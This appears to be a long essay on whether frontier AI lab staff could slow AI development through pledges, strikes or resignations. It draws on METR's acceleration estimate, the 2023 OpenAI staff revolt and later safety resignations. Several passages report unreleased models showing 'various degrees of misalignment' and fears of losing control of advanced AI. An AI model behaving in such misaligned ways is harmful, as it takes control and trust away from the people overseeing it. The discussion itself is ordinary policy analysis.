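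The best evidence on how fast AI is changing AI research comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining Anthropic. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), they reviewed data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. Faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI.

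The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other labs are included. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be easier to speed up than the rest of a researcher's job. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessors found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how well it supports the conclusion.

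METR measured the speed of research, not how much it depended on people. If AI tools make each researcher more productive, the lab loses more progress when one stops working. In the illustration, a lab moving twice as fast still loses 8 days to a 20% stoppage, but it would have made as much progress in those 8 days as it previously made in 16. Researchers lose their power to slow development only when AI can do the parts of the job that still need them.

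There are signs that this is happening too. Anthropic's researchers use the company's models to automate much of their work on new ones, according to Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power*. OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of creating an "automated research intern", Axios reported. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated the trend in Anthropic's internal data. On his projection, Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, and research could be close to fully automated by the end of that year.

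METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though trends like this can stop, and the last parts of a job may be the hardest to automate. Recent surprises have been toward faster progress. Mowshowitz notes that the forecaster Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15–30% this year.

Faster research also raises the number of people needed for a stoppage. If a lab had doubled its speed, 82% of staff would have to stop work to return it to its earlier pace with *a* at 0.4, and 99.9% with *a* at 0.1.

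Lovely urges AI workers to use their bargaining power while it lasts, but some seem to be using it to get higher pay. According to Axios' article on the talent wars, some researchers worry that this power will shrink as AI takes over more of the work of developing models, and this worry is one reason researchers move between companies for more money.

If Anthropic employees' locked-up shares become available over the next year and Todd's projection is roughly right, those who wait to sell before leaving will be able to afford to leave at about the time the company stops needing many of them. A pledge could help, because people can sign now and set a later date for acting, but they would have to guess when their absence would still matter.

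### When would a partial stoppage delay the frontier?

Lovely notes that Palantir took over Project Maven after Google gave it up. If a lab stopped improving its models, rivals could similarly take its place, though they would need time.

Suppose the leading lab stops completely for *K* months, and its closest active rival is *g* months behind. The frontier, meaning the most capable model anyone has, stays where it is until the leader starts again or the rival catches up, so the delay is the shorter of *K* and *g*. If the leader stops for two months and the rival is four months behind, the frontier is delayed by two months and the leader keeps a two-month lead. If the leader stops for a year, the rival catches up after four months and takes the lead, and the remaining eight months add no further delay.

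The gaps between labs are hard to measure. In May 2026 OpenAI's best model scored 160 on an index that combines many benchmarks, compared with 155 for Meta's and 154 for xAI's. One respondent to the May pledge assumed the leaders were gaining 13.6 points a year, and at that rate Meta was a little over four months behind and xAI a little over five. The newest model from DeepSeek, one of the main Chinese labs, had no score yet. The best Chinese models seem to be some months behind the American ones, but the public scores leave out unreleased models that companies are using internally.

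The next table uses simple assumptions to show why it matters who takes part. Two labs are tied for the lead, the next American lab is four months behind them, and the best Chinese lab is eight months behind the leaders. All the labs progress at the same speed unless they stop.

| Who stops completely | Delay from a three-month halt | Delay from a twelve-month halt | Leader after the twelve-month halt |
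|---|---|---|---|
| One leading lab | None | None | The other leading lab, by 12 months |
| Both leading labs | 3 months | 4 months | The next American lab, by 8 months |
| All American labs | 3 months | 8 months | The Chinese lab, by 4 months |
| Every lab | 3 months | 12 months | No change |

On these assumptions, a stoppage at one of two equal labs only puts the other ahead. If both stop, the effect is large even if nobody else joins. For a short halt, the staff of the two leading labs can do as much as the staff of every lab in the world. The May pledge requires all seven labs to take part, which is therefore more than a three-month halt needs, although nervous researchers may not sign without that condition.

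In practice, a refusal would change how fast rivals progress. They might catch up sooner by hiring the people who had stopped work, if those people were willing to join them. But they might also slow down, because a lab that is behind can learn from the leaders, and would have fewer new ideas to draw on if the leaders stopped. Anthropic told METR that it had redacted information that "could accelerate other AI developers", so it evidently believes its methods would be useful to them. According to Transformer, it has also built safeguards into its Fable model to prevent outsiders from using it for frontier AI development.

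### The China objection

The most common reason for rejecting any slowdown is that China would carry on. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "If they were to pull ahead of us on AI, then nothing else matters." Employees can hold a version of this view and still agree that their own work is dangerous, because they may think it would be more dangerous if a lab controlled by an authoritarian state did it. Chinese researchers are also less able to join a pledge, so a stoppage organised by employees would probably fall more heavily on American companies than one agreed between governments.

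How much ground China would gain depends on the size of the stoppage. If 20% of the staff at every American lab stopped work for a year, and *a* were 0.4, American progress would be delayed by about 31 days, which is only part of a lead of several months. The objection is much stronger if nearly everyone stops for a year. Critics who say that strikers are easy to replace cannot also say that a modest strike would give China the lead, because a company that can replace strikers will lose very little time.

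Organisers could also choose a halt shorter than the American lead. This would still be risky, because a rival that got close might try harder, and nobody outside the companies knows exactly how long the lead is. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, stresses that the labs have stronger models internally than the ones they sell. If American companies hold back more than Chinese ones do, their true lead is longer than public scores suggest.

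A more basic reply is that an American lab would gain little by beating a Chinese one to a system that nobody can control. This should persuade people who think that loss of control is likely whoever builds the system. It is less persuasive to those who put the risk at 10% and believe that a Chinese victory would almost certainly be terrible. They might accept that risk unless they thought that a delay could reduce it substantially or that the two countries could agree to slow down together.

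Many supporters of a slowdown want an agreement between the United States and China. Employees cannot negotiate one, but they can try to persuade their own government to seek it. If they succeeded, American officials would still have to persuade China. A unilateral halt might make this easier by showing that the United States was serious, or harder by giving China something it wanted without requiring anything in return.

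### Stopping work to get a government's attention

Some supporters value a stoppage mainly for its effect on governments, which depends less on how long it delays development. A delay of 8 days would hardly change the technology, but if a fifth of the researchers at every leading lab walked out because they feared for people's lives, politicians would find the protest hard to ignore. It could still influence them after automation had made most of the strikers replaceable, as long as people still regarded the strikers as experts.

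For this purpose, the cost of taking part is an advantage. Coxon could say, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", because he had forfeited his shares there. Someone who quits after selling $40 million of shares may be just as sincere, but will find it harder to prove that they aren't just retiring. The listing makes it easier for employees to leave, so each departure becomes weaker evidence of how worried they are. A group could avoid this ambiguity by stopping work together on a date announced beforehand and stating what would bring its members back.

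Outsiders might misread even a dramatic gesture. When an online essay proposed that a frontier lab shut itself down as a warning, one commenter thought most people would see it as an elaborate excuse from a loss-making company as the AI bubble burst. The commenter added that a shutdown by OpenAI or Anthropic might at least get through to ordinary people and policymakers. A walkout from a company that is still growing would be less open to this misreading than a closure, because the staff would have no business failure to cover up.

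The bigger difficulty is how the current US administration would respond. Curi reports that disagreements between researchers and executives have already frustrated policymakers, who see the companies as inconsistent on regulation. One source close to the administration said researchers had "neutered" OpenAI as a leader on policy. An official who shares Bessent's view of China might treat a stoppage as a threat to national security and help the companies keep working rather than consider a slowdown. State legislators have been more receptive, but they cannot negotiate with China.

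Governments also take much longer to act than most researchers could stay off work. A one-month stoppage would probably end before Congress voted. Strikers would have a better chance if they demanded something officials could do quickly, such as making it compulsory to report large training runs. Those reports could help officials enforce a longer slowdown later.

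## Would organised staff push for safety or for speed?

Employees who can stop a lab's work can use that power to demand anything, including things unrelated to safety. In November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave unless the company reinstated the chief executive its board had just dismissed. No other staff at a frontier lab have used their power as forcefully.

### The OpenAI revolt

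OpenAI was then controlled by a non-profit board whose duty was to ensure that AI benefited humanity, not to protect investors. On Friday 17 November the directors voted 4–0 to dismiss Sam Altman and told the public little more than that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Greg Brockman, the company's president, resigned within hours, and three senior researchers followed. Investors spent the weekend trying to bring Altman back, but on Sunday the board appointed an outsider, Emmett Shear, as its second interim chief executive in three days.

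Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new research team, then offered jobs to everyone else at OpenAI. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, explained the offer in May 2026 while testifying in Elon Musk's lawsuit against both companies. According to Courthouse News, he had worried that employees would leave en masse, and wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from founding a new AI company or joining Google or Musk.

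The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reported that 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter to the board by the end of Monday. They threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the remaining directors reinstated him and resigned. They told the directors, "you are incapable of overseeing OpenAI", as quoted in InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*. The signers included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted to dismiss Altman and had written a report accusing him of "a consistent pattern of lying".

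Altman got his job back late on Tuesday. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him, including Sutskever, left the board. Altman agreed to an investigation, which concluded the following March that his conduct "did not mandate removal". He then rejoined the board.

The employees also had a large payout at stake. A group led by the investment firm Thrive Capital was about to buy up to $1 billion of shares from staff and other holders, at an $86 billion valuation of OpenAI. If current staff had sold the whole billion, they would have received about $1.3 million each on average. The Information's *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy* reported that by the Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell no longer expected the deal to go through at that price, if at all. Fortune (2023) called the sale "as good as dead" without Altman. After he returned, The Information reported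 that it was back on track.

It is less certain that the staff would have gone to Microsoft. Siegler, a technology writer, cites a text message from Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, that emerged in the Musk lawsuit. Lightcap put the cost of paying employees for their OpenAI equity at $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's stake. That is more than $30 million per employee, and Microsoft may not have been willing to pay it. Staff also considered Microsoft slow and bureaucratic, according to DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip*, which draws on interviews by Business Insider. But each new signature made it more likely that OpenAI would collapse and its shares would lose their value, so employees who cared only about money had less and less reason not to sign.

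Employees who want to slow AI would find it much harder to get an offer like Microsoft's. An AI company will gladly hire a rival's researchers to keep building AI, but only a charity or a government would pay them to stop.

### Why did they sign?

Many employees liked Altman and credited him with the company's success. Noam Brown, a research scientist who signed, wrote that everyone at OpenAI was united and added, "This is not a civil war" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023). Others were frank about the money. One told Business Insider that Altman was not the best chief executive, but that "millions and millions of dollars and equity are at stake".

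The board also gave its staff good reasons to distrust it. It had dismissed a popular leader without a proper explanation and replaced him twice in a weekend. The signers said that when OpenAI's executives warned the directors that their actions might destroy the company, the directors replied that this would be consistent with its mission. An employee could care a great deal about safety and still conclude that the directors should not be in charge.

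Some may have signed because it was dangerous not to. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on safety at OpenAI, says there was pressure to sign. He agreed that the board should have resigned but did not sign, partly because the letter did not ask for the new board to be independent. In *OpenAI #8*, Mowshowitz notes that a large share of those who refused had left the company six months later. Helen Toner, one of the directors, has also said that many employees feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. In Granovetter's terms, the usual risks had reversed, because the first people to sign took a chance by defying the board, but once most of the company had signed publicly, everyone could see who had not. The last few hundred signatures are therefore weak evidence of what those people wanted.

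Nobody had asked the employees to choose between a faster OpenAI and a safer one, so the revolt looks less bad for advocates of employee power than it would if staff had been rejecting caution itself. Toner testified that the directors had acted over a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight, according to Fortune (2026), and Shear denied at the time that a dispute about safety was the cause. Sutskever's report to the board also accused Altman of creating "an environment not conducive to the development of safe artificial general intelligence", according to Piedmont Exedra (2026), but the staff had not seen this report when they signed.

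The staff's reaction to the remark about destroying the company is more revealing, because the signers quoted it as proof that the directors were unfit. Anyone who wants to halt frontier AI has to accept that a lab may need to give up its business for its mission. But even someone who accepted that could have signed, since destroying OpenAI that week would not have slowed AI much. The researchers would have moved to Microsoft, where no non-profit board could stop them. Sutskever gave a similar reason for his reversal, which he called "a Hail Mary", saying he feared that the turmoil would destroy OpenAI.

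None of these motives would reliably produce a strike for safety. Employees who signed out of loyalty would need a leader who wanted to slow down. Those who signed for the money would oppose a slowdown, because if it succeeded they would lose the jobs and share sale they won back in 2023. Distrust of the people in charge is the motive most likely to carry over, since staff who learned that executives had hidden a dangerous incident might turn on them as quickly as they turned on the board.

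### Are staff less cautious than their managers?

One commenter on the EA Forum post *Could unions be an underrated driver for AI safety policy?* said, based on a small number of conversations, that workers at the major labs seemed less concerned about safety than their managers, so organising them could backfire. Another compared an AI union to those of fossil fuel workers, police officers and dockers, whose interests can differ sharply from the public's, and argued that AI workers would still want their employers to commercialise aggressively.

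A third commenter argued instead that some workers have more reason than managers to push for safety. A company that deploys powerful AI keeps much of the profit while everyone shares the danger, so its managers have reason to talk about safety but not to be careful enough. Workers without stock options, such as the contractors who moderate content for AI companies, gain less from speed and may lose their jobs to the systems they help build.

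But the contractors have little power, and the researchers who do have power usually own shares. If AI takes over the research, those shares may rise sharply in value, which would partly compensate researchers with enough equity for being replaced. The incentive argument is therefore strongest for the workers a lab could most easily do without.

In a separate EA Forum discussion, a writer who had proposed a union said the important question was whether a company that had to bargain with its staff would be more cautious than one that did not, rather than how the two groups' attitudes compared. The writer thought it probably would. Whether this is right depends on what kind of power bargaining gives staff. Suppose managers will approve a project if they think its chance of causing a catastrophe is at most 5%, and staff would accept at most either 2% or 10%. The table shows the highest risk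 the company would accept in each case under different arrangements.

| Who decides | Staff accept up to 2% | Staff accept up to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Managers alone | 5% | 5% |
| Either side can block | 2% | 5% |
| They split the difference | 3.5% | 7.5% |
| Staff get their way | 2% | 10% |

If staff can only block projects, the union's advocate is right that bargaining can make the company more cautious but never less, even if most employees are reckless. But if staff can also push for projects that managers would reject, the effect of bargaining depends on employees' own attitudes to risk.

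Employees can threaten to stop work to speed up development as well as to block it. In the OpenAI revolt, staff forced the board to reverse a decision it had already made by threatening to withhold all their labour, and they could use the same threat against managers who delayed a release. A right to refuse particular projects would be safer in this respect, because employees who like a project gain nothing from a right to decline it.

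A union would also lobby governments. Another participant in that discussion worried that staff who were more cautious than their managers but less cautious than legislators might use the union to weaken the law.

The history of unions is inconclusive on this question. One supporter of collective action knew of no union that had campaigned to speed up dangerous work, while a sceptic replied that unions usually fight hazards to their own members and rarely fight ones that affect everybody, such as carbon pollution. AI risk resembles both kinds of hazard. An out-of-control system could kill the people who built it, as an unsafe mine kills miners, but they would be no more exposed than anyone else, and most of the benefit of preventing such a disaster would go to strangers.

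The events of 2026, which came after the comments about staff and managers, suggest that the answer varies by company and over time. In August, OpenAI's management paused some work after the Hugging Face attack, and Altman said that the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's argument that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause. Two Anthropic employees publicly endorsed Coxon's warning weeks later (Fortune, 2026), so at least some staff were more worried than the company's official position implied. But employees who speak out are rarely typical, so the episode doesn't show what the average employee thinks.

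### What shapes staff opinion?

The labs' staff are not a random sample of people who understand AI. Jasmine Sun, a journalist who interviewed frontier lab researchers off the record for about an hour each, told the podcast host Qureshi that "doomer" has become a low-status label for people who want to slow or regulate technology, and that it discourages impressionable young people from choosing careers in safety. Technical safety research seems to carry less of this stigma, partly because respected pioneers such as Geoffrey Hinton have raised the alarm. If Sun is right, new recruits may be more comfortable working on alignment than calling for a slowdown.

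Sun's interviews also suggest that researchers who worry about AI don't necessarily want to stop building it. When she asked researchers what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old, almost all of them, whatever their politics, said they had no idea. Most expected heavy job losses within a few years, but they kept building. Some think the technology is inevitable, and they might join a slowdown if they saw that rival labs' staff would too. Others want to secure their own future before AI creates a permanent underclass. They are harder to recruit because they would be giving up the money they hope will protect them.

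A few staff would oppose a slowdown on principle. One influential figure in AI told Sun that he worried less about humans losing control than about "the monkeys" (humans) still running things. Sun does not think this view is common inside the labs. Her sample included friends and acquaintances as well as strangers, so it is good evidence that these attitudes exist but not of how common they are.

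Staff opinion also changes as people join and leave. If 300 of a lab's 1,000 employees want a slowdown, 100 of them resign, and only 10 of their replacements agree with them, support falls from 30% to 21% without anybody changing their mind. A commenter on the EA Forum expected companies to add to this effect by screening out applicants who seemed likely to slow them down. Others noted that some researchers had left Google for OpenAI because they found Google too cautious. But turnover can also have the opposite effect. Anthropic has tried to hire people who are worried about AI, and a lab with that reputation may attract them from elsewhere.

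An employee's team predicts their support for a slowdown less reliably than one might expect. Safety researchers may believe that their work makes it reasonable to continue, while Coxon, who wanted to stop, worked on pretraining. A union that recruited only from safety teams might miss some of the strongest supporters of a slowdown, whose absence from work would also matter most.

This turnover limits what we can learn from the OpenAI revolt about the company today. LinkedIn now lists more than 10,000 people at OpenAI. Even if all 770 employees from November 2023 had stayed, they would make up about 7% of the workforce.

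### What about the people who didn't sign?

In 2023, 97% of OpenAI's staff signed the letter supporting their chief executive, while roughly 4% of leading labs' staff signed *Pacing the Frontier* on its first day in 2026. This gap is weak evidence that employees care far more about their chief executive than about the speed of AI, because the circumstances were so different. OpenAI was a small company in 2023, where everyone knew about the letter, colleagues were urging each other to sign, and jobs seemed to depend on it. In 2026, an employee could miss the statement or ignore it without anyone noticing.

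Someone who did not sign *Pacing the Frontier* in 2026 might have been content with the pace of AI, but might equally have thought the wording too weak, distrusted the US government, worried about a future employer, or been away. Those who signed did not necessarily want a slowdown. Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, wrote that AI "is progressing at a rate that our society might not be ready for", but other signers opposed stopping. Most gave no reason, and a copy of the statement made on the first day contains comments from only 70 of the 1,134 signers. The statement therefore doesn't show whether a large majority or a small minority of lab staff wanted a slowdown.

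There appears to be no published poll from 2025 or 2026 that asked a representative sample of lab staff whether they wanted a slowdown. The vote by DeepMind's union members was not about the pace of AI. The most relevant poll that Fortune cites is a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which the typical machine learning researcher put a 5% chance on advances in AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe. The figure rose to 10% when researchers were asked specifically about losing control of advanced AI. Those researchers were not a sample of frontier lab staff, they answered before ChatGPT came out, and they gave a view of the danger but not of what they would do about it.

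### A survey that could tell

A better test would be an anonymous survey asking all staff at the leading labs what they would give up for a slowdown. The survey planned in the May 2026 pledge scheme would ask employees whether they would sign. A broader version would also measure how strongly they felt and whether some would resist.

Employees could say whether they would accept a three-month halt to capabilities work if every leading lab stopped too, first on full pay, then without pay, then if it meant losing some unvested equity. Someone who would halt only on full pay might sign a letter but is unlikely to join a strike. Somebody once suggested asking Anthropic's engineers whether they would stop work for two years on full salary if Dario Amodei asked them to, knowing they would be fired if they refused. Engineers who said no would be a problem even for a company that had decided to slow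 down.

Staff should also be asked what they would give up to *prevent* a slowdown, such as whether they would leave for a lab still going at full speed. Without this question, two labs where 30% of staff would sacrifice pay for a halt would look the same, even if 5% would quit over a halt at the first and 50% at the second. Organising staff at the second lab might produce a revolt like OpenAI's.

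Senior managers should answer the same questions separately, to test the claim that they are more cautious than their workers. Breaking down the results by team would show whether the people who could delay a model are willing to do so. Researchers should report results only for large groups, though, because on a pretraining team of 12, a manager could guess who had answered.

People may exaggerate what they would sacrifice in a hypothetical stoppage, so the figures would probably be upper limits on support for a real one. A low response rate would be a worse problem. If 20% of staff replied and 60% of them wanted a halt, the true share could be anywhere from 12% to 92%. To narrow that range, the organisers would need answers from the people who ignored the letter in July, including those who think the debate is a distraction from their work.

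## Does organised pressure cost safety-minded staff their influence?

Some employees who want a slowdown already have influence without organising. They design the tests that models have to pass, see plans before the public does, and can argue with executives in person. Critics of pledges and strikes, who often share the worry about AI, object that these employees would lose that influence through organised pressure and gain little in return.

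### How staff could lose influence

If some of a lab's safety team have signed a pledge to walk out over certain decisions, an executive who might otherwise ask the team's advice on when to train the next model has a reason to decide first and tell them later. Keeping the signers' names secret could lead managers to distrust people who never signed as well. Suppose 100 of a lab's 1,000 employees sign a secret pledge, and management guesses that half of the signers belong to the 100-person safety team. To management, each member of that team has a 50% chance of being a signer, compared with about 6% for everyone else. Managers might respond by keeping the whole team out of sensitive meetings.

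Recruiters choosing between two equally good applicants may prefer the one who seems less likely to organise colleagues. Managers can dismiss organisers, give them unimportant work, or restrict what employees say in public. In a 2025 online debate, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind guessed that the company would probably withdraw interview permission from a colleague who kept telling podcast hosts that the whole industry was reckless. The researcher thought the company might fire the colleague, but only for giving interviews without permission.

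Resignations also leave fewer safety-minded people at the lab, though the views of their replacements matter less than one might expect. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 employees are safety-minded, meaning that they would accept slower progress in return for less risk, and 100 of them leave. If 10% of their replacements are safety-minded, the lab will have 110 such people, and their share will have fallen from 20% to 11%.

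The departures cause nearly all of that fall. The share would be 11.1% if the company hired nobody, and only 12% if the replacements were as safety-minded as the old workforce. To get back to 20%, the company would have to fill every vacancy with someone worried about safety.

This calculation applies only to people who leave. Researchers who refuse capabilities work but continue safety research, as the May 2026 pledge would allow, remain part of the 20% unless the company dismisses them. Headcount is also a crude measure of influence, since two people who decide whether a model has passed its safety tests may matter more than 50 colleagues who agree with them.

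### Has it happened?

No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure whether labs hide plans from employees who sign letters, or reject applicants who might organise. Both would be hard to detect, because people rarely learn of meetings they weren't invited to or the real reason they weren't hired.

Dismissals are easier to see than lost influence. Google fired employees who protested against Project Nimbus. In April 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, the safety researcher who had declined to sign the letter supporting Sam Altman, and accused him of leaking information. Aschenbrenner says the document in question contained nothing sensitive, and that managers cited his earlier memo to the board about weak security as a reason for firing him instead of warning him. OpenAI disputes his account. Even if he is right, he was acting alone, so his case shows the risk of bypassing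 managers rather than of organising.

Other employees have criticised the race to superintelligence without suffering for it. A capabilities researcher at Anthropic wrote in 2025 that they regularly told colleagues the world's approach to AI was incredibly reckless, and that this had not hurt them socially, though they expected other labs to be less tolerant. An OpenAI employee who opposes a pause defended a colleague's freedom to criticise the race. But stating an opinion threatens a company much less than recruiting people for a walkout.

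Some staff evidently expect trouble if they organise openly. Egypt Independent's *Anthropic AI researcher Jacob Coxon quits, sparking greater concerns about AI safety* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation that drew on about a dozen employees of OpenAI, Meta and Google. They described colleagues organising to raise awareness of AI's risks through encrypted chats and private dinners, as well as internal message channels. People who move a conversation off the company's systems presumably don't want managers to read it. Their caution shows that trust is already limited, but it doesn't show that managers have punished anyone.

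Researchers could test the objection by comparing the later promotions and departures of people who signed "We Will Not Be Divided", the February 2026 letter about military AI, with those of similar colleagues who did not sign. *Pacing the Frontier* would be a poor test because executives signed it too.

### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman studied this trade-off in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), a book about what people do when an organisation they belong to gets worse. They can leave ("exit") or stay and try to change it ("voice"). The possibility of exit strengthens voice, because managers pay more attention to people they might lose. But those who care most about quality are often the first to leave, so the organisation loses its most determined critics. Loyalty can help by keeping them there long enough to be heard.

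If Hirschman is right, employees should make demands before they resign. Suppose the 100 employees in the example say they will leave unless the lab accepts an outside audit, and they have an even chance of getting it. If they get the audit, they stay and the safety-minded share remains at 20%. If they don't, they leave and the share falls to 11%, the same as if they had resigned without asking for anything. However, the threat works only if management believes it, and management may not believe staff who have backed down before.

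How much a lab fears losing employees also depends on their jobs. Losing a pretraining researcher may delay the next model. Some managers may be relieved to lose a safety researcher who keeps objecting to launches, unless the lab needs that person to reassure customers, regulators or new recruits. Safety staff who want their threat to quit to be believable therefore need capabilities researchers to join them.

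Staff gain little from influence they can never use, and they can mistake being heard for having influence. Hirschman discussed officials in Lyndon Johnson's administration who opposed the Vietnam War but did not resign. The White House tolerated them as its official dissenters, which eased their consciences and made their objections so predictable that everyone else could discount them.

*为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026) recounts New York Magazine's interviews with eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Coxon told the magazine that Anthropic's staff debated constantly and wrote essays disagreeing with one another. He said that if both sides were polite enough, one person could accuse another of being about to destroy the world, and then the two would end the video call. A culture like this protects people who object, but it can also make it easy for others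 to tolerate their objections without acting on them.

### What job candidates have won

People with a job offer from a lab are in an unusually good position to make requests, because the lab wants them but doesn't have them yet. An anonymous lab employee has advised candidates to ask for safety measures before accepting, such as a properly staffed alignment team or a public safety plan. The employee had seen candidates win concessions and had heard recruiters say that such requests influence a lab's strategy. The employee also advised candidates who turn down an offer to say why, because the recruiter will have to explain the failure to a manager.

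*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives a similar account from the employer's side. Many of Anthropic's recruits chose it because of some responsible practice, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they rejected why. After a few do, Amodei writes, other companies almost always "become much more interested" in the practice.

Both accounts are hard to check. The anonymous employee described no particular concession, and Amodei named no practice that a rival had copied for this reason. Amodei also has an interest in his account, because it supports the claim that Anthropic makes the industry safer by competing in it. Still, the two accounts come from opposite sides of the hiring process and agree that labs notice why candidates say no. Anthropic reportedly asks applicants about their concern for AI risk, so at least one lab doesn't reject people just for being worried.

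None of this shows that a lab would welcome an organiser. A candidate who asks about the alignment team is showing interest in the job, but one who mentions signing a pledge is warning the lab that they may later stop work. Applicants could avoid this problem by organising before they are hired. If 30 sought-after researchers all asked every lab for the same thing, such as publication of its safety tests, each request would be an ordinary part of negotiating an offer, but the labs would still notice the pattern.

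### The OpenAI departures of 2024

In July 2023 OpenAI created a Superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had resigned in April, estimated that about 16 people remained of the roughly 30 who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence.

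The departures nearly halved this group, as critics of resignation would predict. But those who left may not have given up much influence. Sutskever had helped found OpenAI, yet the team he led struggled to get computing power the company had publicly promised it. Kokotajlo told New York Magazine that OpenAI's managers were very good at listening carefully to everyone, saying they agreed, and then doing nothing.

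Those who left also took their skills elsewhere. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks. Jeff Wu, who spent six years at OpenAI and worked on Superalignment, also went there, though he later left. 不懂经 reports Wu's view that OpenAI justified itself by stressing the benefits of AI and playing down the most extreme risks, while Anthropic stressed the risks and needed to see its competitors as evil. In his account, both concluded that they should build more powerful AI. If Wu is right, safety staff who move between labs may find better colleagues without changing the course of the industry.

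OpenAI's exit agreement also barred departing employees for life from criticising the company, and even from mentioning that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose shares that had already vested, which employees normally keep. Kokotajlo refused to sign, though his shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

Vox revealed the terms in May 2024. Altman said he was embarrassed, had not known about the threat to vested shares, and that OpenAI had never carried it out. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested shares. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI had told former employees that it was releasing most of them from their promise not to criticise the company and that they could keep their shares, and Kokotajlo kept his.

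Such agreements undermine the case for exit, because a resignation puts little pressure on a company if nobody may explain it. OpenAI never acted on its threat, but the threat could still keep people quiet because employees deciding whether to sign couldn't know that the company wouldn't carry it out. OpenAI dropped the threat soon after the public learned of it, so Kokotajlo's refusal to sign also benefited people who had signed. A group of employees could prepare for such threats by comparing their contracts before anyone resigns.

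### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, a 27-year-old Briton who had studied mathematics, joined OpenAI in 2023 and moved to Anthropic in May 2026. At first the work felt much like other mathematical research, and he thought he could leave the philosophy and strategy to others. By the time he left, what Anthropic expected its next models to do made him think he might be really afraid of them, or at least of the generation after. Researchers still had to supply ideas and supervise the models closely, but Coxon foresaw a model that had equally good ideas and needed only to be told to do good research.

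A conversation with Anthropic's head of research about the company's plans for the next year convinced Coxon that he didn't want to take part. By his account, some of the people involved no longer expected governments to regulate AI in time, and had even less hope of international cooperation. He had assumed that all of society would take AI seriously as superintelligence approached.

*A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reprints the post in which Coxon announced his resignation on 8 September. Coxon wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sound measured in the press express fear in private. He said many people at OpenAI had not absorbed how much was at stake, while people at Anthropic understood but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to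 get there first. He called this a "hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack" (Slack is an office messaging service).

The post was more hopeful about coordination than many reports of it suggested. Coxon thought the Hugging Face attack had made agreements between American labs more feasible, but that preventing a global race might require sacrifices such as a temporary ban on making models more capable. He asked researchers at the labs whether they should keep their heads down or "take this moment to call for different conditions", which they can do without resigning.

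Coxon did not accuse Anthropic of breaking its rules. He told Axios he had not seen it compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he was worried about what would happen next, saying, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." Stanciuc points out that Coxon called the labs' safety work inadequate for the pressure it was under, not fake. He left the industry altogether, so no rival gained a researcher.

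### Colleagues who agreed and stayed

Anthropic employees reacted warmly in an internal group chat that The New York Times saw. One wrote that Coxon had said in public what they had all been saying. Another was glad that he had taken the discussion outside the company.

Some said so under their own names. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, said Coxon was correct and that Anthropic was "trying its best" but was "not clearly on track" to solve alignment for superintelligence. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) describes a thread by Samuel Marks, who leads the company's Cognitive Oversight team. Speaking only for himself, Marks wrote that developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that researchers have no reliable way to align AI, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

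There are no reports that Anthropic punished either of them, so at least some employees can say very alarming things about their employer's work without losing their jobs. But both were senior, and neither had made threats. A company that markets itself on safety would also have found it hard to dismiss its head of alignment science for worrying about safety, especially two months before its stock market listing. A junior engineer who asked colleagues to stop work might get a very different response.

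Marks also claimed that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If this is true of Anthropic, its managers have less reason to regard worried staff as opponents. They might still keep plans from those staff, since a manager can share a researcher's fears but disagree about whether to walk out.

Four months after joining Anthropic, Coxon had heard enough about its plans for the coming year to resign and speak out publicly. That gives management a reason to show such plans to fewer people, especially new staff. But doing so would hurt Anthropic's research, since researchers who don't know what colleagues are doing repeat work and miss mistakes. In November, Axios reported fears about unreleased models, which suggests that worried staff at both Anthropic and OpenAI still had some access to internal information.

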